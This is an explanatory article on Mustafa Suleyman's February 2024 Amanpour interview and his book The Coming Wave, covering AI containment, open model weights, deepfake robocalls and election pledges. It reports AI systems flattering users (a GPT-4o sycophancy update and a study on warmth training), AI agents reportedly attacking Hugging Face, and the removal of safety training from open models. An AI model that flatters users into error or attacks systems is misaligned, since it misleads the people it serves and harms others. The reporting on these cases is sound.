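# Mustafa Suleyman's interview with Christiane Amanpour on The Coming Wave (February 2024)

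## The broadcast and the book behind it

On 1 February 2024 the journalist Christiane Amanpour broadcast an interview with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the artificial intelligence company DeepMind, about his book *The Coming Wave*. They spoke in her London studio. The programme airs as *Amanpour* on CNN and as *Amanpour and Company* on American public television. PBS and the broadcaster WNET launched *Amanpour and Company* in collaboration with CNN in September 2018, according to PBS (2024). The edition ran for 55 minutes and 44 seconds, and Suleyman was the first of three guests, followed by the actor Jeffrey Wright and the columnist Max Boot.

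The book is about keeping control of AI and synthetic biology (designing new organisms or redesigning existing ones). But the conversation was mostly about faked voices and images, regulation, jobs, and war.

### The date, the repeat and an earlier appearance

The interview dates from 1 February 2024, several months after *The Coming Wave* came out in September 2023. PBS (2024) gives that date for the transcript, and CNN's *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2024) gives it for the podcast. The broadcast itself also supports this date. Amanpour opened by telling viewers that the European Union had "today" pledged another 50 billion euros to Ukraine, and European leaders agreed that package on 1 February 2024.

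Suleyman is also missing from the programme's guest lists for the weeks around publication. SCETV's *Amanpour and Company* covers 28 August to 6 September 2023, and later SCETV lists run to 18 September and then to 28 September. The only evidence that doesn't fit is a page from South Dakota's public broadcaster. SDPB (2024) is headed "February 1, 2024" but gives the air date as 31 January, which can't be right if Amanpour's "today" is correct.

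PBS stations showed the edition again on 6 May 2024. WETA's *Amanpour and Company* (2024) lists the same guests, description and running time (to the second) for that day.

Suleyman had appeared on the programme once before, on 16 August 2023, when the writer Walter Isaacson, rather than Amanpour, interviewed him and the political scientist Ian Bremmer about their *Foreign Affairs* article, "The AI Power Paradox". In that conversation, which PBS's *Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman on the Race to Regulate AI* (2023) reproduces, Suleyman and Bremmer proposed an international panel on AI like the UN's climate panel, talks between the United States and China to prevent an arms race, and a board of governments and companies to handle AI crises as they happen. Isaacson mentioned *The Coming Wave* as a forthcoming book.

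### Suleyman's career

Suleyman dropped out of Oxford to help start a telephone counselling service, the Muslim Youth Helpline, and then worked on human rights policy with the Mayor of London. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. *The Coming Wave*, which Suleyman wrote with the writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar, describes the founders' goal as replicating human intelligence. Google bought the company in 2014. Suleyman ran its applied AI work, moved to a policy role at Google's parent company in 2019, and left in 2022 to found Inflection AI with Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn. This chronology comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, which interviewed him on its podcast in September 2023.

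Suleyman was running Inflection when Amanpour interviewed him, but he had left by the time of the repeat. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote to staff that Suleyman had joined the company to lead its consumer AI work, including the Copilot assistant, and would report directly to Nadella. Sina's *DeepMind联合创始人加盟微软* (2026) is a Chinese summary of that letter.

Two years later, Microsoft gave Copilot to Jacob Andreou, freeing Suleyman to build new models and drive the company's work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, according to Reuters' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026). GeekWire's *Microsoft revamps Copilot structure, elevating former Snap exec* called this a narrowing of his role. The focus on superintelligence differs from what he told 80,000 Hours in 2023, when he said Inflection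 was not trying to build a superintelligence at all. He remains chief executive of Microsoft AI, the title Landymore (2026) gave him on 8 November 2026 in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*.

### The interview, question by question

Amanpour began by saying that 2023 had been the year of AI and, largely, of "catastrophizing" about it, and asked what people should know now. Suleyman answered that the panic and hype were drawing attention away from the practical work of making AI useful, cheap and widely available. He cited the polite responses of Pi, Inflection's chatbot, as evidence that people can control such systems. Amanpour responded by bringing up Frankenstein's monster and a faked telephone message in President Biden's voice. Suleyman said that AI should have no part in elections and that the big technology companies should act against impersonation before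 any law required it. She asked why anyone should trust an industry that had never regulated itself. He agreed that regulation was necessary, but expected it to be slow and often misdirected. When she raised faked images of Taylor Swift and parents' complaints to Congress about social media, he said he could answer only for the tools he released himself.

On jobs, Suleyman forecast a decade in which AI helps workers, followed in the very long term by replacement. When Amanpour asked what replaced workers should expect, he suggested job shares and AI aides for existing roles. She then quoted Vladimir Putin as saying that only one person may speak with Putin's voice. Suleyman said Putin had "no chance", because these technologies spread by default, partly through open models that anyone can download and alter. He could imagine tools in five or ten years that would cause enormous instability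 if left unchecked, a sentence the producers placed at the start of the programme. Asked about OpenAI and the military, he said he had long opposed autonomous weapons. His greatest hope was a perfect tutor in every pocket. Amanpour's last worry was that AI would make people dumber and lazier, and he answered that the calculator had not done so.

### The argument of *The Coming Wave*

Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that throughout history, nearly every important technology gets cheaper and easier to use and then spreads, and its makers lose control of it along the way. *From the Page* (Suleyman, 2025), an extract from the third chapter, includes the example of Thomas Edison, who meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind and was horrified that most buyers wanted music. It also includes refrigerator makers, who did not intend to damage the ozone layer. Suleyman and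 Bhaskar use the term "containment problem" for the tendency of technologies to spread widely, with effects that nobody can predict or control.

The second step is that the coming wave makes the old problem much more dangerous. AI and synthetic biology act on intelligence and life, which the authors think the whole human world rests on. They name four features that make the new technologies harder to contain. Small groups can do harm out of proportion to their size (asymmetry), the technologies develop very fast (hyper-evolution), they serve almost any purpose (omni-use), and they can increasingly act without a person directing them (autonomy). The possible disasters they list include huge cyberattacks, automated wars and engineered pandemics. They grant that each may be unlikely, but argue that even a slim chance of something so large calls for urgent attention. They also argue that companies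 and states have too much money and power at stake to stop on their own.

The Coming Wave then describes what it calls the dilemma. If the technologies spread freely, somebody may cause a catastrophe. A government could try to prevent this by watching everyone all the time, but that would be a dystopia. The book argues that abandoning the technologies would not solve the problem either, because stagnant societies tend to collapse and the world needs new tools for problems such as climate change and ageing populations. The remaining option is a "narrow path", a balance between openness and closure that avoids both catastrophe and dystopia.

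Containment would keep humanity on that path. In their glossary, Suleyman and Bhaskar define it as the "ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". In the extract, it sometimes also means preventing a technology from spreading in the first place. Elsewhere in the book, they describe containment as a set of technical, social and legal mechanisms that work together.

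The book's first chapter, "Containment Is Not Possible", is in tension with its thirteenth, "Containment Must Be Possible", because needing containment does not show that it can be achieved. A review in Issues in Science and Technology estimates that three-quarters of the book supports the first title, and calls the policy proposals its most problematic part. But Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* calls the proposals generally sensible. The authors write that they would like nothing more than to be wrong about how hard containment is.

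Their proposals take the form of ten steps, which 80,000 Hours set out in *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*. About half of them have some echo in the interview:

- **Choke points.** In the book these are mainly points in the supply of hardware where governments could slow development and buy time. On air Suleyman used the same phrase for the big technology companies through which people get access to AI.
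- **Critics as makers.** The book asks critics to help build the technology. Suleyman's use of Pi as an example of good conduct rests on the same idea.
- **Businesses with motives besides profit.** The conditions that DeepMind's founders set when Google bought the company belong here.
- **Governments that understand AI.** This is the interview's call for agile, technical regulators. In 2023 Suleyman had gone further and asked for government licensing of powerful systems, as Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reported.
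- **A public movement.** On air this shrank to a remark about putting more pressure on platforms.

Neither Amanpour nor Suleyman mentioned safety research on the scale of the Apollo programme, audits of what AI models can do, or treaties against the spread of the most dangerous capabilities. The word "containment" does not appear in the transcript.

### Pessimism aversion and the first answer on air

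Suleyman and Bhaskar use the term "pessimism aversion" for people's tendency, strongest among elites, to "ignore, downplay, or reject narratives they see as overly negative". They class it as a form of optimism bias.

The opening chapter's evidence is anecdotal. A few years after founding DeepMind, Suleyman showed a dozen leading technology founders and executives some slides about the threats from AI, ending with a still from *The Simpsons* in which the townspeople advance with clubs and torches. His audience was unmoved and told him that AI would create new jobs and make people more productive. Shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, he attended a university seminar at which a professor explained how easily someone might soon make a deadly new pathogen. Suleyman writes that he joined the other participants in looking for reasons why this could not be so, and then in going out to dinner.

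Someone who had just read that chapter would find Suleyman's first answer in the interview odd. He treats anxiety as the natural first reaction to any new technology and says he tends to concentrate on making AI work and making it cheap. But in the book, the trouble begins with falling costs and wide availability.

His appeals to precedent raise a similar problem. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman's The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes the book's criticism of people who say that regulation dealt with cars, planes and medicines and will deal with this too. The book calls this "the classic pessimism-averse answer", a way to shrug the problem off. Yet when he spoke to NPR (2023) that October, Suleyman himself cited airlines, electricity and nuclear safety, and urged people to be "confident and optimistic" about governing AI. To Amanpour he cited online music and the livestreaming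 of mass shootings. These positions don't flatly contradict each other, since better regulation is one of the book's ten steps and the book criticizes people who stop there. Still, someone who knew only the interview would be unlikely to guess that Suleyman had written against this kind of reassurance.

Suleyman may have been adjusting the message to a general audience, since he has said that he does something like this. He told 80,000 Hours that he had spent his career feeling like "the weirdo in the corner" who raises the alarm, and that he rejected the labels of optimist and pessimist. He said that talk of misuse by hostile people had persuaded national security officials, but talk of superintelligence had put policymakers off because it sounded like speculation. Near the end, his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that he seemed reluctant to discuss misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues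 aims its makers did not intend. Suleyman apologised, called it a critical issue that needed ten times as many people, and explained that he had been speaking of "the tactics of talking about these things publicly".

That explains why superintelligence didn't come up in the Amanpour interview, but not why he volunteered so little about deliberate misuse, the subject he recommended. General audiences hadn't stopped him before. He had explained containment on public radio the week the book was published, in Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023). In August 2023, on Amanpour's programme, he had told Isaacson that AI could act as a coach for people making bioweapons. Nine days before the February broadcast, he called the risks "colossal" in *Containment for AI* (Suleyman, 2024).

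The difference in emphasis probably owes more to the questions than to the audience. Isaacson had asked him directly why people should worry. Amanpour asked him to comment on a year of catastrophising, then worked through recent news, and never put the book's thesis to him. He also had a product to promote, Pi, which he mentioned in four of his answers. Most likely, he held both views and led with the one that suited the question and his company. That is a milder criticism than inconsistency, but it makes the interview a poor guide to the book.

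### Newport and "doom trolling"

On 26 June 2026 Cal Newport, a professor of computer science at Georgetown University, made nearly the opposite complaint on the same programme, arguing that AI leaders frighten the public far too much. In PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), he applies the title phrase to companies that try to convince their own customers that their products might cause massive devastation.

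Newport gave his interviewer, Hari Sreenivasan, several possible motives for apocalyptic talk about AI. A company that may be building the most powerful tool in history faces fewer questions about its revenue. Such talk also attracts engineers in San Francisco who already think that way, and it may lead to rules that only large firms can meet. He thought the main reason, though, was simply that people in Silicon Valley talk like this. As evidence, he cited Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which had presented its Mythos model as too dangerous to release and then released it with added safeguards about six weeks later. He also noted that executives had softened their predictions about jobs around the time Anthropic and OpenAI began talking to bankers about selling shares. He wanted companies to treat AI as a normal technology and justify it product by product, with outside safety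 checks like those for cars.

Newport named OpenAI and Anthropic and did not mention Suleyman. His criticism mostly wouldn't apply to the February 2024 interview anyway, since Suleyman sounded rather like Newport when he told Amanpour that AI systems are tools and "real products". It applies more to the book. Newport objects to companies that pose as "reluctant stewards of an inevitable technology", and *The Coming Wave* presents the spread of technology as very close to inevitable. Suleyman had also told 80,000 Hours, in defence of Inflection's large training runs, that others would develop such models whether or not he took part. Newport answers arguments of this type by saying that product safety has never worked that way, and that a seller can't excuse a harmful product by pointing to a rival who sells it too.

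Pessimism aversion and doom trolling are theories about why people say what they do. Neither can settle whether a given warning is true, since an executive may profit from an alarm that is also correct. Later events provided some evidence against Newport's view. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) recounts that by September 2026 AI agents from OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. This was an actual incident rather than a warning. In the same month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Marketing seems an unlikely motive for a resignation, though Newport's point about Silicon Valley's culture could perhaps be extended to explain it.

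Suleyman was still speaking in both registers that month. He told Herrera that an estimate by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 10 per cent, was "not really a helpful frame". He was also in a public dispute with Anthropic over its treatment of Claude as possibly conscious. "We must not sleepwalk", he warned, as quoted in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026). He argued that training Claude in this way could make AI impossible to control. TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* reports that he called the possible result a "catastrophic threat to human civilization".

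## Whether AI can be controlled: the Pi chatbot and open models

Suleyman offered Pi's politeness as proof that "we can actually control these A.I. systems". That is hard to reconcile with his answer about Putin, in which he said that such technologies "by default, proliferate", because people find them useful and reproduce them as open models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") are public. If AI spreads like that, Inflection's control over Pi is weak evidence that AI in general can be controlled, because other people will run most AI systems.

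The claims don't quite contradict each other. In PBS's transcript, Suleyman says proliferation will happen if nobody restrains it, and he hopes that controlled services will replace open models as they did in music. His case for control therefore depends largely on how much Pi demonstrated and whether the music comparison is sound.

### Pi as evidence of control

Suleyman told Amanpour that it was very difficult to get Pi to say anything offensive. Five months earlier, he had made a stronger claim to 80,000 Hours, saying that no known jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a chatbot into ignoring its rules) worked on Pi and inviting listeners to send him any that did. He said this was because Inflection had trained the model very heavily on human feedback and had deliberately made it less general. Pi did not write code, and other developers could not build their own products on it.

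So Pi was easier to control partly because it did less. Limiting what a product can do is a good way to make it safe, but it doesn't help a company that wants its AI to write software or work alone for hours. The leading companies have since built such systems.

Suleyman had an argument for extending the lesson to stronger systems. He told 80,000 Hours that people had expected language models always to be toxic and biased, but that larger models had turned out to be easier to steer. If that trend continued, control would improve along with capability. But his evidence concerned how models talk. In the same conversation, he said that autonomy and recursive self-improvement (AI that rewrites and retrains itself) should make developers pause. Inflection was working on neither, so Pi lacked both of the properties that Suleyman thought would make AI hard to control.

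### What warmth can cost

Pi's warmth may not even be a sign of good control in ordinary conversation. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the Oxford researchers Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effects of training a model to be warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models of 8 billion to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten replies.

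The warm models had higher error rates on all four sets of test questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. These are large increases, since the original models were wrong between 4 and 35 per cent of the time. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of the four averages. The gap between warm and original models was 7.4 points on plain questions, but 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', often because they agreed with the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

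Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether the training had simply damaged the models, and found that it mostly hadn't. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but the smallest did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Training three of the models on cold, blunt replies left their accuracy roughly unchanged or improved it. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

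The title of the team's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, was more confident, and the change from "makes" to "can" seems right. Nobody tested Pi. The researchers say that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training, and that messages combining personal disclosure, emotional cues and a factual question may be rare in practice. They also think it may be possible to train a model to disagree kindly, as a skilled therapist does. Still, a developer can make a model more pleasant while unknowingly making its answers less accurate.

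This happened to OpenAI in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

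OpenAI fixed the problem within days, which one could read as support for Suleyman, but it could do so only because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls. Commercial incentives also work against his hope that other companies would copy Pi's example. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in *Science* in which people preferred flattering chatbots to frank ones, even when the flattering ones gave them bad advice.

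### Suleyman's views on control since 2024

Suleyman has since become less confident about control. His essay *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (August 2025) warned about AI that isn't conscious but imitates consciousness so well that people campaign for its rights. He wrote that he had had such ideas in the back of his mind since Inflection began making Pi. He wanted companies to avoid building such AI, and his list of its ingredients includes fluent language, memory and an empathetic personality, the quality he had offered Amanpour as proof of control.

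He still saw AI as something people make, and argued that seemingly conscious AI would exist only if somebody engineered it. He therefore thought developers should build systems that don't claim to have feelings and that sometimes break the illusion of being a person. But he also thought that anyone with a laptop and some cloud credits would be able to make a seemingly conscious AI, and he called its arrival "inevitable and unwelcome". The interview has the same tension, in that each developer has a choice but it doesn't matter much, because someone else will choose differently.

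Suleyman later described the problem of control much more starkly in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) than he had on television. He wrote that people would have to contain, forever, a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. Every laboratory, start-up and government would need to take part, even before considering "the bad actors and the crazy garage tinkerers". He said that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met, nor anyone else, had a reassuring answer.

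He proposed building "humanist superintelligence", which would be extremely capable in particular fields but have limited autonomy. His main example was a Microsoft system for medical diagnosis that solved 85 per cent of a set of very hard published cases, against about 20 per cent for the best doctors. A system that only diagnoses illness should be easier to contain than one that can do anything, and this approach worked for Pi. However, the first application he lists, a companion that would help everyone learn, get things done and feel supported, isn't limited to a narrow domain. He also conceded that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely, and that companies and governments would need to coordinate to prevent this.

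In 2026 he started asking other companies for that coordination. *‘Now's the time’ for top labs to coordinate on safety* (Herrera, 2026) reports that it would involve companies disclosing to third parties how capable their models are. His dispute with Anthropic that September was also about control. According to Constantin, he objected to a passage saying that Claude should feel free to refuse to help Anthropic, as a "conscientious objector". The passage is in Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic uses to shape the model's behaviour. Microsoft has mixed interests, since it invests in Anthropic but wants to stop paying for its models. *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness* (Dastin, 2026) reports that Suleyman said he shared Anthropic's focus on managing AI safely.

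His language had also changed. He had told Amanpour "This is a tool", but Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a ‘New Silicon Species’, Says Mustafa Suleyman* (2026) reports that he described advanced AI as a possible new species that could compete with human abilities. Then, around the start of December, he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", as quoted in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). International Business Times' *If AI cannot be aligned with humans, companies should stop building it* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had just published their own statements on safety and human oversight.

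This rule is stricter than anything in the interview. He also admits that nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of a superintelligence, so the rule seems to imply that nobody should be building a general one yet. He could reply that Microsoft is building a more limited kind. But then the rule restrains only companies that accept it, and open models make this a much bigger problem.

### The comparison with online music

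Suleyman told Amanpour that people had once got their music and films by sharing files with one another, and that open models were in a similar phase. He said AI needed "much more controlled systems that regulate the spread of this kind of value", but didn't say what those systems would be.

Lawsuits alone did little to stop music piracy. Record companies defeated the file-sharing service Napster in court in 2001, and its users moved to other networks. Apple began selling single songs cheaply in 2003, and Spotify and its rivals later offered almost all music for a monthly fee, or free with advertisements. The usual explanation for the decline of piracy is that legal services became more convenient than illegal ones, and that lawsuits helped to a lesser extent.

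Convenience could well draw most people to controlled AI services, and most people already use chatbots that run on a company's own computers. But a listener who switched to Spotify got the same song, whereas someone who wants an AI system without safeguards can't get it from a company that insists on them, however convenient its service is. A record company that wins back 95 per cent of its listeners has also mostly solved its problem, while *The Coming Wave* is concerned with technologies that one small group can use to do enormous damage.

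A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. When someone sends ChatGPT a message, OpenAI's computers do the calculation, and OpenAI can monitor it, change it or stop it. A person who has downloaded a model's weights does the calculation on their own machine, without the developer's involvement. Rob Wiblin told Suleyman in the 80,000 Hours interview that a company which gives out the weights has given up control over what happens next. Wiblin also thought it trivial to strip out a model's safety training. Suleyman disagreed, saying it took significant expertise, and Wiblin partly conceded.

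In the warmth study, Ibrahim and colleagues changed the character of open models using fewer than two thousand conversations and a server with two or three specialised chips. The models' refusals remained intact, so the study doesn't show that removing safeguards is equally easy, but it cites earlier work in which further training removed safeguards.

AI is easier to control than music was in one respect. Millions of people had the songs and could share them, but only a few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and each decides whether to publish the weights. Access can be restricted until the weights are published, so the argument about open models is mostly about whether to release them.

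### Open models in 2023 and in 2026

Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Llama 2, the open model Meta released in 2023, had not materially increased the risk of catastrophe, and that it was good to have such models available. He objected to "naive open source", by which he meant publishing every new generation of the most powerful models indefinitely. He thought models hundreds or thousands of times larger might give small groups, or even individuals, powers that only states have had, and he wanted people to discuss restrictions before that happened.

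Open models are cheap and anyone can experiment with them, and Suleyman agreed that open software had been an engine of progress. He also accepted that the argument for restricting open models sounded bad coming from him, since he ran a well-funded company that would benefit from restrictions, and called this "a bit of a total conflict of interest". One critic had compared restricting open models to trying to stop the rain by catching it in your hands. Suleyman thought this was a very good rebuttal and said the task was "insanely hard", but that people had to discuss it anyway. Defenders of open models could also cite his statement that concentrated power is as dangerous as power that spreads too widely.

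Suleyman overestimated how long there was to prepare. He was "pretty confident" that open models would stay two to three years behind the best closed ones for at least five years. In late 2026 they are only months behind. In 2023 Wiblin had raised American lawmakers' worry that Meta was handing strategic technology to China. The best open models are now Chinese, so an American law against publishing weights would not affect them.

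The strongest of them is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent. The filtering therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, probably because breaking into software uses the same skills as writing it.

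Suleyman had told 80,000 Hours that developers could remove dangerous content from training and that it would be hard to restore afterwards, though he wasn't certain. Kimi K3.1 Pro offers limited support for his view, since filtering does work a bit. But Moonshot released the model on 23 October 2026 and could withdraw it or tighten its safeguards only until it published the weights on 4 November. Since then, anyone with the equipment has been able to train the missing material back in.

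On air, Suleyman imagined "enormous instability" in five or ten years, which would be between 2029 and 2034. A high score on a hacking test doesn't mean that this instability has already arrived, but it seems more likely to come early than late. *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Suleyman now expects models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest. If open models stay only months behind, such a model would be available to download by about 2029.

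### Biological misuse

The book's best case for restriction is biology, which does not come up in the interview. In August 2023, Suleyman told Isaacson that AI could coach people making bioweapons, and said he had seen experimental tests of this. According to PBS's transcript, he said such a coach would replace some of the training the work normally requires, which "reduces the barrier to entry". A month later he still thought the danger was real, but he was more careful, telling 80,000 Hours that the knowledge was already available on the web and that people should ask what risk a particular model adds.

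Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that added risk in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This counts against the simplest version of Suleyman's warning, in which a chatbot turns a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. However, a trial of this size could miss a small effect, and people with some training might benefit more than novices.

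The models also dated from mid-2025. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic was treating the model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons rather than new ones. This is a developer's judgement about its own product, and it doesn't show that anyone could make such a weapon with the model's help. Anthropic can keep safeguards around Claude and strengthen them later, but if open models reach the same level some months afterwards, their developers will not be able to do this once they have released the weights.

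### Resilience instead of containment

Some researchers think restriction is the wrong goal. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments can't keep powerful AI in a few hands for long, because too many groups know how to build it, and that trying might make things worse. If safety depends on nobody else having the technology, a single leak defeats it, and a world that relies on a few companies is vulnerable when one of them fails. They would rather strengthen society's defences against misuse, whoever the attacker is and whatever model they have. An email filter, for example, can catch a fraudulent message without knowing which AI wrote it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which they wrote with Rishi Bommasani, calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

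Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good example for their side. No Western regulator could have stopped its release, and dealing with it is now up to the people who maintain software and can fix that software's flaws.

Suleyman's answer, as far as he has given one, is that containment doesn't have to be complete. He told 80,000 Hours that the aim was to make things as hard as possible for people with bad intentions, since "you can't completely eliminate the risk". The choke points in The Coming Wave serve the same purpose. They would only provide a delay, but people could use that time to build defences, so on this view restriction and resilience are compatible.

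A delay is more useful against some threats than others. Even a short one helps defenders against hacking, because programmers can often repair a software flaw within days of finding it. Vaccines, hospital capacity and systems for detecting new diseases take far longer to prepare, and a failure could kill a great many people, so restriction is more valuable in biology than in hacking. But restricting only the leading closed models currently gives defenders a few months. A longer delay would require the developers of open models to filter biological material much more effectively than Moonshot filtered cyberattacks, or to stop publishing the weights of their strongest systems.

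## Company promises before regulation: faked voices, faked images and weapons

Amanpour challenged Suleyman, saying that technology companies had never regulated themselves and that Europe wanted to regulate them because profit drives them.

Suleyman agreed regulation was needed, but said it would be slow and tend to deal with "the last wave of technology". Until it caught up, he wanted the companies at what he called "choke points", such as Google, Facebook and TikTok, to declare that they would do everything they could to stop AI from imitating politicians. (Open models bypass these companies.) He said the companies had already managed something similar with livestreamed shootings.

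Suleyman's argument depends on companies acting faster than lawmakers and keeping their promises until there is a law. Amanpour accepted that companies had the technology but doubted that they wanted to use it.

Suleyman's career gives her some support. He told 80,000 Hours that he had spent much of his time at DeepMind trying to give outsiders some oversight of its work, which was painful because "power doesn't want that". Google spent two years setting up an ethics board of nine independent members, who could not legally block anything and would see only what the company showed them. Campaigners objected to a conservative member's remarks about gay and transgender people, other members resigned, and the board collapsed within a week of its announcement. Google's parent company then dropped a plan to turn DeepMind into a separate company with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions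 affected.

Suleyman still thought promises were worth making. In July 2023, Inflection and six other companies made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House, including one to develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated audio and images. He said taking part let Inflection put safety at the centre of such discussions.

### The Christchurch comparison

On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook said afterwards that fewer than 200 people had watched the stream live and that nobody had reported it until 12 minutes after the stream ended. The company removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the next 24 hours, blocking 1.2 million of them at upload.

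Platforms did get better at stopping livestreamed attacks. When a gunman streamed the murder of ten people in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, the streaming service Twitch cut him off less than two minutes after the shooting began, much faster than before. Suleyman told Amanpour that platforms had become very good at detecting when such a stream "was about to happen" and could shut it off within seconds, but in Buffalo Twitch reacted to an attack already under way. Viewers had also saved the video, and one copy on another site drew more than three million views.

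In this precedent, the companies improved mostly under heavy political pressure after the Christchurch massacre. Within three weeks of the attack, Australia passed a law that threatened platforms with large fines for leaving such videos up. In May 2019 the leaders of New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments by governments and companies.

Faked voices are also harder to catch than copies of a known video. Once a platform has identified a violent video, it can share a digital fingerprint of the file so that other platforms can block copies automatically, but a new fake has no fingerprint on record. The fake that Amanpour played to Suleyman went out by telephone, so Google, Facebook and TikTok could not have stopped it.

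### The cloned Biden voice

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, sent the call to thousands of New Hampshire voters two days before the state's presidential primary on 23 January 2024. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination, but the Phillips campaign denied any involvement. According to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025), a street magician told NBC News that Kramer had hired him to make the recording. The magician said it took him less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. Kramer made the calls appear to come from a prominent local Democrat, and later said he had meant them as a warning about AI.

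The American telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), responded faster than Suleyman's account of regulation suggests. Its commissioners adopted a ruling on AI voices, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), on 2 February, the day after the interview aired, and released it six days later. They didn't need a new law because they ruled that a cloned voice is an "artificial" voice under a 1991 act on unwanted calls.

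Robocalls that use AI voices remain legal, but callers must follow the same restrictions as for any other artificial or recorded voice, as the law firm Wiley explained in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). The FCC (2024) exaggerated when it announced that it had made AI voices in robocalls illegal.

Punishing Kramer was harder. The FCC (2024) proposed fining him $6 million in May 2024 for faking the caller's number, rather than for faking Biden's voice. It confirmed the fine in September and gave him 30 days to pay before it referred the case to the Justice Department, according to Nextgov's *Mastermind behind Biden AI robocalls fined $6M by FCC* (2024). State prosecutors also charged him with 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. The defence argued that the primary was a mere straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not approved it, and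 that the message never gave Biden's name. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reported that the jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025, although he had admitted organising the calls.

The League of Women Voters also sued him. Kramer ignored the case, and in November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters. The judge also permanently barred him from running similar schemes, according to Free Speech For People, a legal advocacy group. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he refused to pay either the $22,500 or the FCC's fine.

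The law had more effect on the companies that carried the calls. Lingo Telecom agreed to pay $1 million, and the three companies in the League's lawsuit settled. Suleyman was therefore right that choke points matter, but in this case a regulator and a court applied the pressure.

### The election accord

The companies announced their own response on 16 February 2024, eight days after the FCC's ruling. Bruegel's *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* lists Inflection among the twenty original signers, and the number later grew to 27. The agreement they signed, the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), covers convincing fake audio, video and images of candidates and election officials, as well as false information about how to vote. This is close to what Suleyman had asked for on air. But the commitments ran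 only "through 2024" and excluded tools sold mainly to businesses, and many were promises to try, such as "seeking to detect" fakes.

A year later the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reviewed the companies' progress reports in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). Companies could report by answering a letter from Senator Mark Warner, providing an update on the accord's website or responding to a request from the Brennan Center itself. Most answered the senator, but fewer than half used either of the other two options. The average report addressed about two-thirds of the eight commitments. The researchers relied on the companies' own accounts because the accord gave outsiders no way to check them.

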